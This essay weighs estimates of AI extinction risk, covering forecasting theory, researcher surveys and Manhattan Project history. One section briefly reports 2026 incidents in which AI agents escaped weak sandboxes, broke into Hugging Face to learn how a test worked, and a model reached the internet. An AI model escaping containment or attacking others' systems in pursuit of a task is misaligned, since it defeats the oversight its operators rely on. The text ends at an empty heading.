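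Extinction by AI has no good reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases from which to estimate the risk. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of a crash from the records of similar drivers, and a different choice of records might change the answer by 20 per cent. People have suggested animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes for AI, but we can learn little from either about whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend drawn from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low figure. But that figure would describe current AI, and the fears concern future systems.

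Another way to estimate a risk is to reason from a tested theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Forecasts about AI rely on much weaker assumptions, such as the idea that a machine would need about as many computations as a human brain to match it. These assumptions have nothing to do with whether people could control the machine.

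Estimates of extinction risk from AI therefore rest on personal judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent.

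A good track record reveals very little about how someone handles rare events, so it doesn't show whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except when it is below ε = 1 per cent, in which case G gives ε. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G is wrong on only a fraction ε of questions. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, F's average advantage per question is about ε². Chance gives the scores a variance of about 0.1, so telling the two apart takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ questions, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, which squares each error, the advantage is about ε³ and the number of questions rises to 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

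These figures are so large because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. F and G would disagree on only about 1,000 of them. Overestimates of rare events are therefore easier to detect than the essay claims, but its argument still succeeds because nobody has a thousand past questions that resemble extinction by AI.

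The essay also gives two reasons to expect estimates to be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. The logarithmic scoring rule infinitely penalizes forecasters who give zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages them to err upwards. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development.

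### Replies to the reliability argument

A reader of the essay asked whether uncertainty also weakens the essay's own argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but that is also a forecast about something unprecedented. The reader suggested that policies should be helpful on balance whether the risk is high or negligible. This seems a fair amendment, and it removes much of the essay's case against restrictions.

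In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus made the related point that everyone who supports or opposes a policy relies on some estimate of the risk. Giving that estimate as a number makes clear what they mean by a word like "negligible" and what would change their minds. In one of the post's examples, a person puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1 per cent. If the attack happened, this person would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1 per cent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is one in 100,000, already ten times the original estimate. The mistake rather supports the case for using numbers, since nobody could have spotted it if the person had only said "very unlikely".

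Legislators who vote for or against a rule rely on some estimate of the risk, even if they never state one. The threshold for adopting a rule is, as before, *C*/(*C* + *D*), where *C* is the cost of a needless rule and *D* is the loss that a needed one prevents. Suppose for simplicity that the chance that the rule is needed equals the chance of extinction. If *D* is a thousand times *C*, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent, and the median estimates of both groups in the tournament are above it, so both would adopt the rule. If *D* is only 50 times *C*, the threshold is about 2 per cent, and the two groups would make different choices.

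Unreliable estimates therefore matter most for measures that require large sacrifices, such as a halt to development, and least for those that require small ones. But Narayanan and Kapoor raise a good objection to using this rule to justify drastic action. If *D* includes every human life that might ever exist, almost any probability justifies almost any sacrifice. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes belief in God rational. The rule is useful only if people limit *D*, and they can't work out what the limit should be from knowing how AI works.

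Others have tried to supply the missing reference class. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, compared several candidates and obtained starting probabilities of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. This shows that people can take the risk seriously without pure speculation. But the highest figure is more than 1,600 times the lowest, which is the kind of spread that Narayanan and Kapoor criticize.

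Estimates of extinction risk are also partly forecasts of what governments will do. A researcher who puts the risk at 5 per cent may be assuming that governments will act in time. If officials take the low number as a reason to do nothing, the estimate no longer applies.

### What surveys of researchers find

The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known survey of AI researchers. Katja Grace has led it four times, and in AI Impacts' *FAQ* she argues that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings. The latest results came out in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, long before the summer's incidents. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, 1,489 people answered the question about extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. Their mean answer was 18 per cent and their median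 10 per cent.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One of several versions of the extinction question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or some "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered that version, giving a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. In both surveys the mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high figures.

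Other surveys use different thresholds. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which experts considered a disaster far smaller than extinction.

| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
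| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,489 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 10% |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | More than 270 AI experts | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, without further safeguards | 10% |

The 10 per cent median in the AI Impacts results covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so it doesn't mean that a typical researcher sees a 10 per cent chance of everyone dying. Disempowerment could leave people alive but no longer in charge, and Freitas Groff's comparison suggests that this is considerably more likely than extinction. The response rate is a bigger problem, because only about a tenth of the researchers contacted for the latest survey replied, and people who worry about AI may have been keener to take part. If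 everyone who didn't reply would have answered below 10 per cent, only about one in twenty of those contacted would give a figure of 10 per cent or more. The true share is probably well above that, but the rise in the median from 5 to 10 per cent could partly reflect who replied.

The audience at a Harvard event on existential risk, whose median estimate beforehand was about 50 per cent, is an extreme case of self-selection. Interviews with staff have the same weakness. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 per cent. Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious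 of her because an AI company pays her.

The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel of experts and forecasters. In late spring 2026 it asked them about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10 per cent of the world's population, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. The article itself concludes that AI probably won't kill everyone, but the odds are still worrying.

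Small differences in wording can matter a lot. The institute once asked panellists what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute first reported as if it were the probability of rapid progress. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the post announcing the panel, describes the correction.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is relevant to policy, but it isn't an estimate of extinction risk, because a researcher might want a slowdown to protect jobs or prevent cyberattacks.

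### What the 2026 incidents show

The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes the attack on Hugging Face as partly what people who fear AI have long worried about. LeCun says that the agents did exactly what people had asked, and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". Both descriptions can be true, because a system that breaks into another company to help with its assigned task is a fairly good example of the problem that alignment researchers study.

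The incidents are strong evidence that agents can escape weak isolation and coordinate an attack, and that a developer may not notice in time. They are much weaker evidence of extinction risk. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to find out how a test worked, a much more limited aim than gaining lasting power or making a pathogen.

How much the incidents should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on how likely those incidents would have been if AI were easy to control. LeCun would expect careless companies to have leaks in any case, so the incidents should change his estimate little. Suppose two people put the risk at 1 per cent and 10 per cent, and agree that such incidents are three times as likely if AI will eventually kill everyone as they are if it won't. Their estimates should rise to about 3 per cent and 25 per cent, so both should worry more, but they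 will still disagree.

Their disagreement is mostly about whether containment can keep up as models improve. LeCun calls the incidents "totally preventable". An OpenAI model reached the internet in September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, so prevention may be harder than he suggests. But the model got out through a configuration error, the sort of ordinary mistake he blames.

### The UN panel members' warning

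Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI criticised apocalyptic rhetoric at an event in New York on September 21, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Asked about statements such as Coxon's, Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa objected that people had long treated AI risk as either the end of everything or nothing that mattered.

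Barral works for a company that would benefit from calmer discussion. It's harder to suspect Bengio of self-interest, because he wants governments to prepare for automated AI research. He distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations. He added that shouting achieves little, because the other side can shout just as loudly.

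Agents have broken out of tests, but researchers can only extrapolate that more capable agents would escape for good. In July, Bengio said that science can't currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. His claim is about missing evidence, so someone can accept it without believing that a catastrophe is likely.

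None of the three said that the risk was small or that researchers should stop talking about it. In July, Ressa had called the risks of the current path too high.

### From the size of the risk to who should decide

Most people who think extinction risk is low don't conclude that researchers have no reason to take part in policy, and most who think it is high don't conclude that researchers ought to be in charge. Others often make these inferences too quickly.

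| | Governments should make the binding decisions | Researchers should make them |
|---|---|---|
| **Extinction is a serious risk** | Hinton; Ladish | |
| **Extinction risk is not a good basis for policy** | Narayanan and Kapoor; LeCun, for applications of AI | LeCun, for research |

NDTV reports that Hinton puts the chance of extinction at about 10 per cent. In the September paper, he and his co-authors ask governments to monitor automated AI research and prepare to constrain it. Jeffrey Ladish told Palisade that he had left Anthropic because AI development needs real government oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor want legislatures to act through normal lawmaking. LeCun would regulate applications of AI but not research, which would leave research decisions largely to the people who do the research.

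No one in the table both fears extinction and wants researchers to make rules for everyone else. Irving comes closest, since he thinks companies could stop on their own without waiting for an agreement. But a company's decision to stop building doesn't bind its competitors.

Everyone in the table argues publicly about policy, including the sceptics. LeCun spoke in Seoul against slowing AI development, Narayanan says that he and Kapoor have long advised policymakers, and Marcus recommended measures to the US Senate in 2023. Showing that a danger is exaggerated takes as much expertise as showing that it is real. If LeCun kept quiet because he thought the risk was low, legislators would hear mainly from people who think it is high.

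Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". If he is right, that is a good reason to warn governments soon. They would still have to decide which companies should stop, for how long and at whose expense, and Christiano's knowledge of AI gives him no special authority over those choices.

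Researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction differ by a factor of 100 or more. This complicates the argument that, if a single mistake could kill everyone, the decision should go to whoever is least likely to err, because someone would first have to choose which researchers to trust. That choice would be political, and the people whose lives were at stake would have a strong claim to make it.

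## What nuclear weapons scientists did, and how far the comparison holds

In 1945 the scientists building the atomic bomb gave the US government conflicting advice about how to use it. People who argue about AI have drawn opposite lessons from this. Some think the scientists were right to leave the bomb's use to the country's leaders, while others think they spoke up too late and that AI researchers should avoid the same mistake.

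People who work on AI often draw the second lesson. One of them, writing in Scientific American, is determined "that we not repeat the nuclear weapons story". Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July 2026 letter, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. An essay in The Atlantic is more favourable to the nuclear scientists and presents those who demanded limits on the bomb as a model for AI developers.

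Most of what the scientists wrote in 1945 is now public, and it fits neither lesson very well.

### The plan before the protests

Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, set up an Interim Committee in May 1945 to recommend how to use the bomb and what to do about atomic energy after the war. Its eight members included three who had moved into administration, Vannevar Bush from engineering, James Conant from chemistry and Karl Compton from physics. A Scientific Panel of four physicists advised the committee: Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, Arthur Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory. Other scientists worked with air force officers on a list of target cities.

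At a meeting on May 31, Lawrence suggested demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese before using it on them. The Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb* gives the reasons for rejecting this: the bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and the weapon would lose its shock value. The committee preferred to bomb a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, as soon as possible and without warning. Stimson told President Harry Truman this on June 6.

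Scientists took part in the decision to use the bomb from the beginning, though perhaps partly for show. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said the Interim Committee's purpose was "not so much to obtain its advice" as to show the public that the War Department had not decided alone. Arthur Compton thought the bomb's use had been a foregone conclusion from the start. Both remarks appear in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014).

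### The Franck Report

On June 2 Arthur Compton briefed the staff of the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago on the committee's conclusions. Some of them wanted to give a second opinion, and seven scientists led by James Franck, a Nobel prize-winning physicist who had left Nazi Germany, finished one by June 11. The report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems (1945), usually called the Franck Report, is the fullest statement of the scientists' case against a surprise attack.

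In the Franck Report, Manhattan Project scientists wrote that they did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy. They felt a duty to speak because they were a small group of citizens aware of a grave danger unknown to the rest of humanity. They thought earlier scientists could disclaim responsibility for how their discoveries were used, but that nuclear power was too dangerous for them to do the same.

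The Franck Report argues against an early surprise nuclear attack on Japan, whether or not countries could agree to control nuclear weapons. If they could, a surprise attack would destroy the trust such an agreement requires, so the United States should first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It could still use the bomb on Japan later if the UN and the American public approved. If no agreement was possible, an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first explosion that the world learned about, so the United States should delay even a demonstration and use the time to extend its lead.

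The reasoning is careful, but its conclusion depends on how much weight the reader gives to the future. Franck and his colleagues accepted that a surprise attack might save American lives in the war, but judged that other considerations might outweigh this. Their knowledge of nuclear physics did not help them make that judgement.

The scientists' forecasts were mixed. They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union, with some help from spies, tested its first bomb in August 1949. They did worse on the bomb's power, expecting it to take about ten years to reach the equivalent of 20,000 tons of TNT. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki eight weeks later was roughly that powerful. Groves kept each laboratory from knowing much about the others' work, which may explain the error. The report was weakest on defence. It suggested scattering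 the country's people and industry so that no area of 500 square miles would be worth attacking, and it gave the area of the United States as six million square miles, which is far too large.

### The Scientific Panel's two pages

The Interim Committee had asked its Scientific Panel to comment on the first use of the bomb. Oppenheimer signed the panel's reply on June 16 for all four members. In that reply, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) fairly describe the disagreement among their fellow scientists and the reasons on each side. They write that they can propose no demonstration likely to end the war and "see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". In the next paragraph they say they have no "special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems of atomic power.

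The Panel's disclaimer did little to limit its advice. It answered the whole question of whether a demonstration would end the war, though this was one of Ballantyne's hybridized questions. The answer depended partly on what the bomb could do, which the four physicists knew better than almost anyone, and partly on how Japan's government would react, about which they had no particular knowledge.

Even the technical half of the Panel's answer had little work behind it. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) points out in *Martian perspectives* that people on the project had repeatedly urged a bloodless use of the bomb, but nobody had done any technical work to make one realistic, while enormous effort had gone into making the weapon more deadly. If the Panel had said that no one had studied the question, or had set out what a demonstration would require, it would have come closer to Pielke's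 honest broker.

The Panel also recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb before it was used and inviting them to suggest ways to cooperate. On June 21 the Interim Committee accepted the Panel's advice against a demonstration, an option it had already rejected three weeks before. But it reduced the advice about other countries to a suggestion that Truman mention a new kind of weapon at the Potsdam conference in July.

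### Szilard's petition and Teller's reply

Leo Szilard, who had helped start the project and signed the Franck Report, tried to appeal directly to the president. His first petition, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. Szilard collected 59 signatures in Chicago on July 3, but he never submitted this version and rewrote it to win more support.

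The final version of Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated July 17, had 70 signatures, including his own. In it, Szilard accepted that the bomb might be used if the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, still refused to surrender. He asked Truman to decide in light of the moral responsibilities involved. The petition left the decision entirely to the president, though people sometimes cite Szilard as a scientist who claimed a right to decide.

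Szilard made a stronger claim in a letter asking colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos to sign the earlier version of the petition. Because the public did not know about the bomb, he wrote, the people who had worked on it "alone are in a position to form an opinion" (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). He regarded them as a sample of the population that happened to know, and did not say that they had better judgement than other people. His argument would therefore be much weaker once everyone else knew too.

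Szilard added that scientists who kept quiet would have less excuse than Germans who had failed to protest against Nazi crimes, because the scientists risked only their superiors' displeasure. On the same day, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser looking for something to use against Szilard (Groves, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*).

Edward Teller, at Los Alamos, declined to sign Szilard's petition. Teller (1945), in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, argued that the accident of having built the bomb should not give scientists "the responsibility of having a voice in how it is to be used". He thought that responsibility belonged to the people as a whole, who could exercise it only if they knew the facts. He therefore felt entitled to work for only one cause, an end to secrecy about the broad issues.

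This states the deference view well, but the argument had a serious flaw in July 1945. Teller expected the secrecy to end when the military situation permitted, which meant after the bomb had been used. Until then the people as a whole could not decide anything, and a scientist who kept quiet was deferring to a few officials. Teller was also less neutral than he claimed. He wrote that "actual combat use might even be the best thing" for convincing the public that the next war would be fatal.

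Oppenheimer had helped to change Teller's mind. In a later interview, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Teller recalled Oppenheimer saying that scientists had "no business to meddle in political pressure of that kind". Teller said he was ashamed to have given in. Yet Oppenheimer had signed the Panel's advice on the bomb's use only weeks before. He seems to have objected to uninvited pressure on the government rather than to scientists giving political advice.

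In his memoirs, Teller concluded that Szilard had been right that the scientists had a special responsibility, and that Oppenheimer had been right that they knew little about politics. He thought they should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent the details to Truman. That would have used their technical knowledge and given the president another option.

### What reached Truman

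| Document | Addressed to | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum by Szilard, spring 1945 | Truman | James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, refused to pass it on |
| Franck Report, June 11 | Stimson's committee | The committee sided with its own Panel |
| Scientific Panel's advice, June 16 | Stimson's committee | The committee accepted its view of a demonstration |
| Teller's letter, early July | Szilard | Teller sent a copy to Oppenheimer |
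| Szilard's petition, July 17 | Truman | Stimson's assistant filed it as secret |

Groves had insisted that the petition go through official channels, so Szilard gave it to Arthur Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, who passed it to Groves. Groves didn't forward it to Stimson's office until August. Truman never saw it, and the Franck Report seems to have gone no further than Stimson's committee.

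Truman may not have known much about the plan either. Wellerstein argues in *What You May Not Know About Truman* that Truman made only one real decision about the bomb before the bombings, when he supported Stimson in taking Kyoto off the target list. Truman apparently thought he was choosing a military base over a city. On this account, he learned only on August 8 that Hiroshima was a city, and had no warning of the attack on Nagasaki the next day. On August 10 he ordered that atomic bombings stop and told his cabinet he was horrified at killing "all those kids".

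Wellerstein says his argument is an interpretation. He told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that he has seen no evidence from the time that Truman saw the final order to strike, although most historians assume that he did. Ross (2026), in the generally admiring review *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, calls this part of the argument the book's most original and provocative.

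If Wellerstein is right, the summer of 1945 is evidence against deferring to elected leaders. The scientists who kept quiet were relying on Truman, who left nearly everything to his subordinates and misunderstood what they had planned. The Franck Report referred to the "wholesale destruction of civilian life", so reading it would have corrected his most important mistake. It might not have changed his decision, but he did stop the bombing soon after learning the facts.

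Only some of the scientists spoke up too late. Szilard had argued for a demonstration since 1942, before the project was fully under way. But *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) quotes the physicist Hans Bethe as saying that he and his colleagues began to think about the moral implications only after the bomb had dropped on Japan. Very few refused to continue working on the bomb. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, when it was clear that Germany had no bomb, and is usually described as the only scientist who left on moral grounds. The main obstacle for those who objected in time was that their objections had to pass through the people they disagreed with.

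### What the scientists won in Congress

After the war the scientists could speak in public. The Panel was among the first to change its tone. In June its four members had disclaimed special competence in politics. On August 17 Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee*, told Stimson that much more powerful weapons were coming and that they knew of no adequate defence. They made a "unanimous and urgent recommendation" that the government take every step needed to make future wars impossible.

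That autumn the War Department supported the May-Johnson bill, which would have allowed serving officers to sit on a new atomic energy commission and punished breaches of secrecy with long prison sentences. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence backed it, but many younger scientists were alarmed. The groups they had formed at the project's sites joined as the Federation of Atomic Scientists, and they lobbied Congress and talked to the press until the bill stalled. Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put a civilian commission in charge.

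This was the scientists' clearest success, and several things had changed since July. The public now knew about the bomb, Congress had not yet made up its mind, and voters had opinions on whether control should be civilian or military. Ross's review makes clear that Truman also wanted to keep the bomb away from the generals, so the lobbying was only part of the reason for the success.

The scientists also didn't get the law most of them wanted. In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser write that the act made whole categories of nuclear knowledge "born secret", meaning classified unless an official released them. It also gave the government a monopoly on the materials that fuel bombs and reactors. The victory over the military was temporary too, because Truman transferred a small number of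 bombs to military custody during the Korean War, though he kept the sole authority to order their use.

### The failed plan for international control

Early in 1946 the State Department asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist among them. The chairman, David Lilienthal, ran a public power authority, and the others were executives from Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company. The group worked on almost nothing else for seven weeks.

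In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) explain openly how they came to advocate a policy. They had expected only to list several options with their strengths and weaknesses, but as they studied the facts they found that they agreed. They proposed an international authority that would run the dangerous activities itself and leave the safe ones to nations and companies, because they didn't think inspectors alone could police countries that had only promised not to build bombs.

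The government published the report as a basis for discussion rather than as its own policy. The committee that sent it to the secretary of state estimated that the first disclosures under the plan might shorten another country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. But it said the government should decide, through its constitutional processes, when the United States should stop making bombs.

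Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan at the United Nations, a choice Ross counts among his missteps. Baruch added penalties that no country could veto, the Soviet Union rejected this, and the talks failed. The original version probably wouldn't have succeeded either, since Stalin was already building a bomb and would have had to let foreigners run much of his nuclear industry. The consultants had done about as well as advisers can. They combined different kinds of expertise, had full access to the facts and left the decision to others, but good advice couldn't make the American and Soviet governments trust each other.

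### What it cost them

Someone in the government sorted the signers of Szilard's petition into "Important" and "Not Important", and recorded when many of them left the project. The archivist Gene Dannen, who published the petition with its signers' job titles, thinks officials used these lists to retaliate. Szilard was famous enough to escape serious harm. Few of the others worked on weapons again, some because they couldn't get security clearance and some because they no longer wanted to.

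As the Cold War deepened, the FBI and the House Committee on Un-American Activities smeared several of the Federation's members with leaks and allegations of communist sympathies, according to Aidinoff and Kaiser. They write that officials often refused to show the members' lawyers the evidence, citing national security. The physicist Edward Condon, who directed the National Bureau of Standards, went through loyalty hearings in 1948 and 1952, according to a summary of his oral history at the American Institute of Physics.

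Oppenheimer's fall was the most public. In 1949 he chaired a committee that advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Fermi, who served on it, later testified that "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born". Truman approved the weapon anyway. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on Oppenheimer's loyalty, at which Teller testified against him. The commission revoked his security clearance, partly for his past communist associations and partly for his advice on the hydrogen bomb. The US government annulled the decision in 2022, long after his death.

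Teller suffered too, since many physicists never forgave him for his testimony, but he kept his influence. He had written in a 1945 letter that scientists should have no voice in how the bomb was used. He then campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, helped to found a second weapons laboratory, opposed the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests and urged Ronald Reagan to pursue missile defence. In his memoirs he disowned part of the letter and said that scientists should share in these decisions "with everyone else in our democracy". His career suggests that the government treated advocates very differently depending on whether they wanted more weapons or fewer, though it doesn't refute the letter's argument.

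### Who owns the technology, and who buys it

The US government owned the bomb and was its only customer. DuPont, which built the plutonium plant, was reimbursed for its costs and paid a fee of one dollar. The Scientific Panel could therefore say with some truth that scientists had "no proprietary rights" in atomic energy. An AI company has proprietary rights in its models, though most of its researchers don't control them.

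As a result, an AI researcher who says nothing leaves the decision first to her employer, unless a law applies, while a chemist in Chicago who said nothing left it to the government. Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* draws on the nuclear story to argue that decisions about AI can't be left to technology companies alone. Someone who thinks researchers should defer to others on governance has reason to agree.

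The difference in customers matters most when developers want to refuse a government. The scientists of 1945 could resign, but they couldn't withhold the bomb from an army that already had it. A company with many other customers can refuse a government's terms, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's in 2026. An article from NYU Stern compares AI engineers to the Manhattan Project's scientists, who felt powerless because they lacked the authority to impose limits. That description fits most individual engineers, but it fits the people who run the companies poorly because they can impose limits.

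### Secrecy

In 1945 the scientists' strongest argument for speaking was that nobody else could. AI developers now argue about policy in public almost continuously. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists positions people in the industry took over five days in July. Nvidia's chief executive promoted open models, which anyone can download. Amodei called for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on chips, Mark Zuckerberg wanted advanced AI to be widely available, and employees published the letter on pacing development. Senior executives also signed the letter, as Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, whereas Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, did not sign Szilard's petition.

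Szilard's claim that only insiders could form an opinion doesn't apply to AI in general, because a citizen can use a frontier model, read the arguments and form a view. The claim is still partly true of matters internal to the companies, such as unreleased models, failed tests and how much of the research AI does. Teller's demand to make the facts public is more useful here than Szilard's argument, and researchers who disagree on other questions could support it.

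Open debate hasn't removed the fear of speaking. Nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 people to sign *Pacing the Frontier* (267) did so anonymously, according to a copy of the signatory list made the day the letter appeared in July. About three quarters of all the signers worked for Anthropic or OpenAI, the two companies that welcomed the letter. Anonymity protects signers from being listed by officials, as Szilard's were, but it also prevents readers from judging their expertise.

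If governments took over frontier development, the comparison between AI and the bomb would hold much better. In 2025 the US Department of Energy called for a "new Manhattan Project" for AI. Ross replied in Common Dreams that the original was a warning, not a blueprint. Government control might satisfy the argument from legitimacy but make it much harder for researchers to tell the public anything.

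### The builders' financial stake

Teller told Szilard that the project had brought him more trouble than pleasure, and that he had joined it because the problems interested him. Nobody on it became rich from the bomb, whereas many AI researchers own shares in their employers, and some would lose a fortune if a law halted their work. *Michael Nielsen remarks on Oppenheimer* describes the physicist's meeting with a senior person at an AI start-up who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50 per cent. When asked why they worked there, the person said "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". This is only one anecdote, but a scientist on the bomb project could not have given quite the same reason in 1945.

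AI researchers' financial stake in their work is therefore a reason to trust them less than the nuclear scientists when they say that the work should continue. It is a weaker reason to doubt them when they ask for limits, unless those limits would help their employer. The nuclear scientists lacked that financial stake, but they still came under suspicion from opponents who questioned their loyalty.

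### One decision or many

Advice about whether to use the first atomic bomb was useless once it had been dropped. AI has had no single moment like that. Companies train, test, release and update models all the time, so a warning that comes too late for one model may still be in time for the next. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, an essay by Martin and Halina from about 2019, adds that after the first nuclear test everyone on the project knew they had succeeded, whereas researchers don't agree on how to recognise artificial general intelligence.

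Some researchers expect AI to reach such a moment eventually. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". If he is right, there may be a point after which warnings are useless, though Chan and colleagues' calculations don't settle whether that point exists.

The years after 1945 are probably a better comparison than the summer of 1945. From then until 1954, officials had to make one decision after another about tests, custody, secrecy and the hydrogen bomb, and scientists advised and lobbied on every side. A scientist who lost one argument could take part in the next if he still had his clearance. This is closer to an AI researcher's position, and it makes the treatment of dissenters more important, because a government or company that punishes them loses their advice on later decisions.

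### How far the expertise is spread

Martin and Halina observe that the war and the migration of scientists from Europe in the 1930s let the United States gather an unusual share of the world's experts on one project with one goal. AI researchers work for competing companies and universities in many countries, so a legislature that distrusts OpenAI's scientists can ask Anthropic's, or a professor. Truman's advisers had much less choice, because almost everyone who understood the bomb worked for Groves.

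The same spread makes it harder for researchers to control the technology themselves. It was already hard in 1939, when Szilard asked physicists to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Some refused because they wanted credit for their discoveries. When journals later began withholding papers, Soviet physicists noticed their absence and took it as confirmation that nuclear weapons were possible. An AI company that suddenly stopped publishing in some area might well give its rivals a similar hint.

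Franck and his colleagues thought the simplest form of international control was to ration uranium ore. People who want to limit AI often focus on advanced chips for the same reason, since few companies make them and inspectors can count them. The comparison is weaker for theft, because a stolen model can be copied, unlike a stolen bomb.

Martin and Halina's cost comparison is out of date. They estimated that the Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in modern terms and thought no AI project came near that, but Anthropic alone has since raised more than twice that amount on the stock market. They suggest that the electrical grid is a better comparison for AI than the bomb. Private companies built the grid piece by piece, people disagreed about who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. The grid is much closer to AI in its ownership, but it has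 no equivalent to the fear that an AI system could break into another company's computers.

### Lessons from the historians

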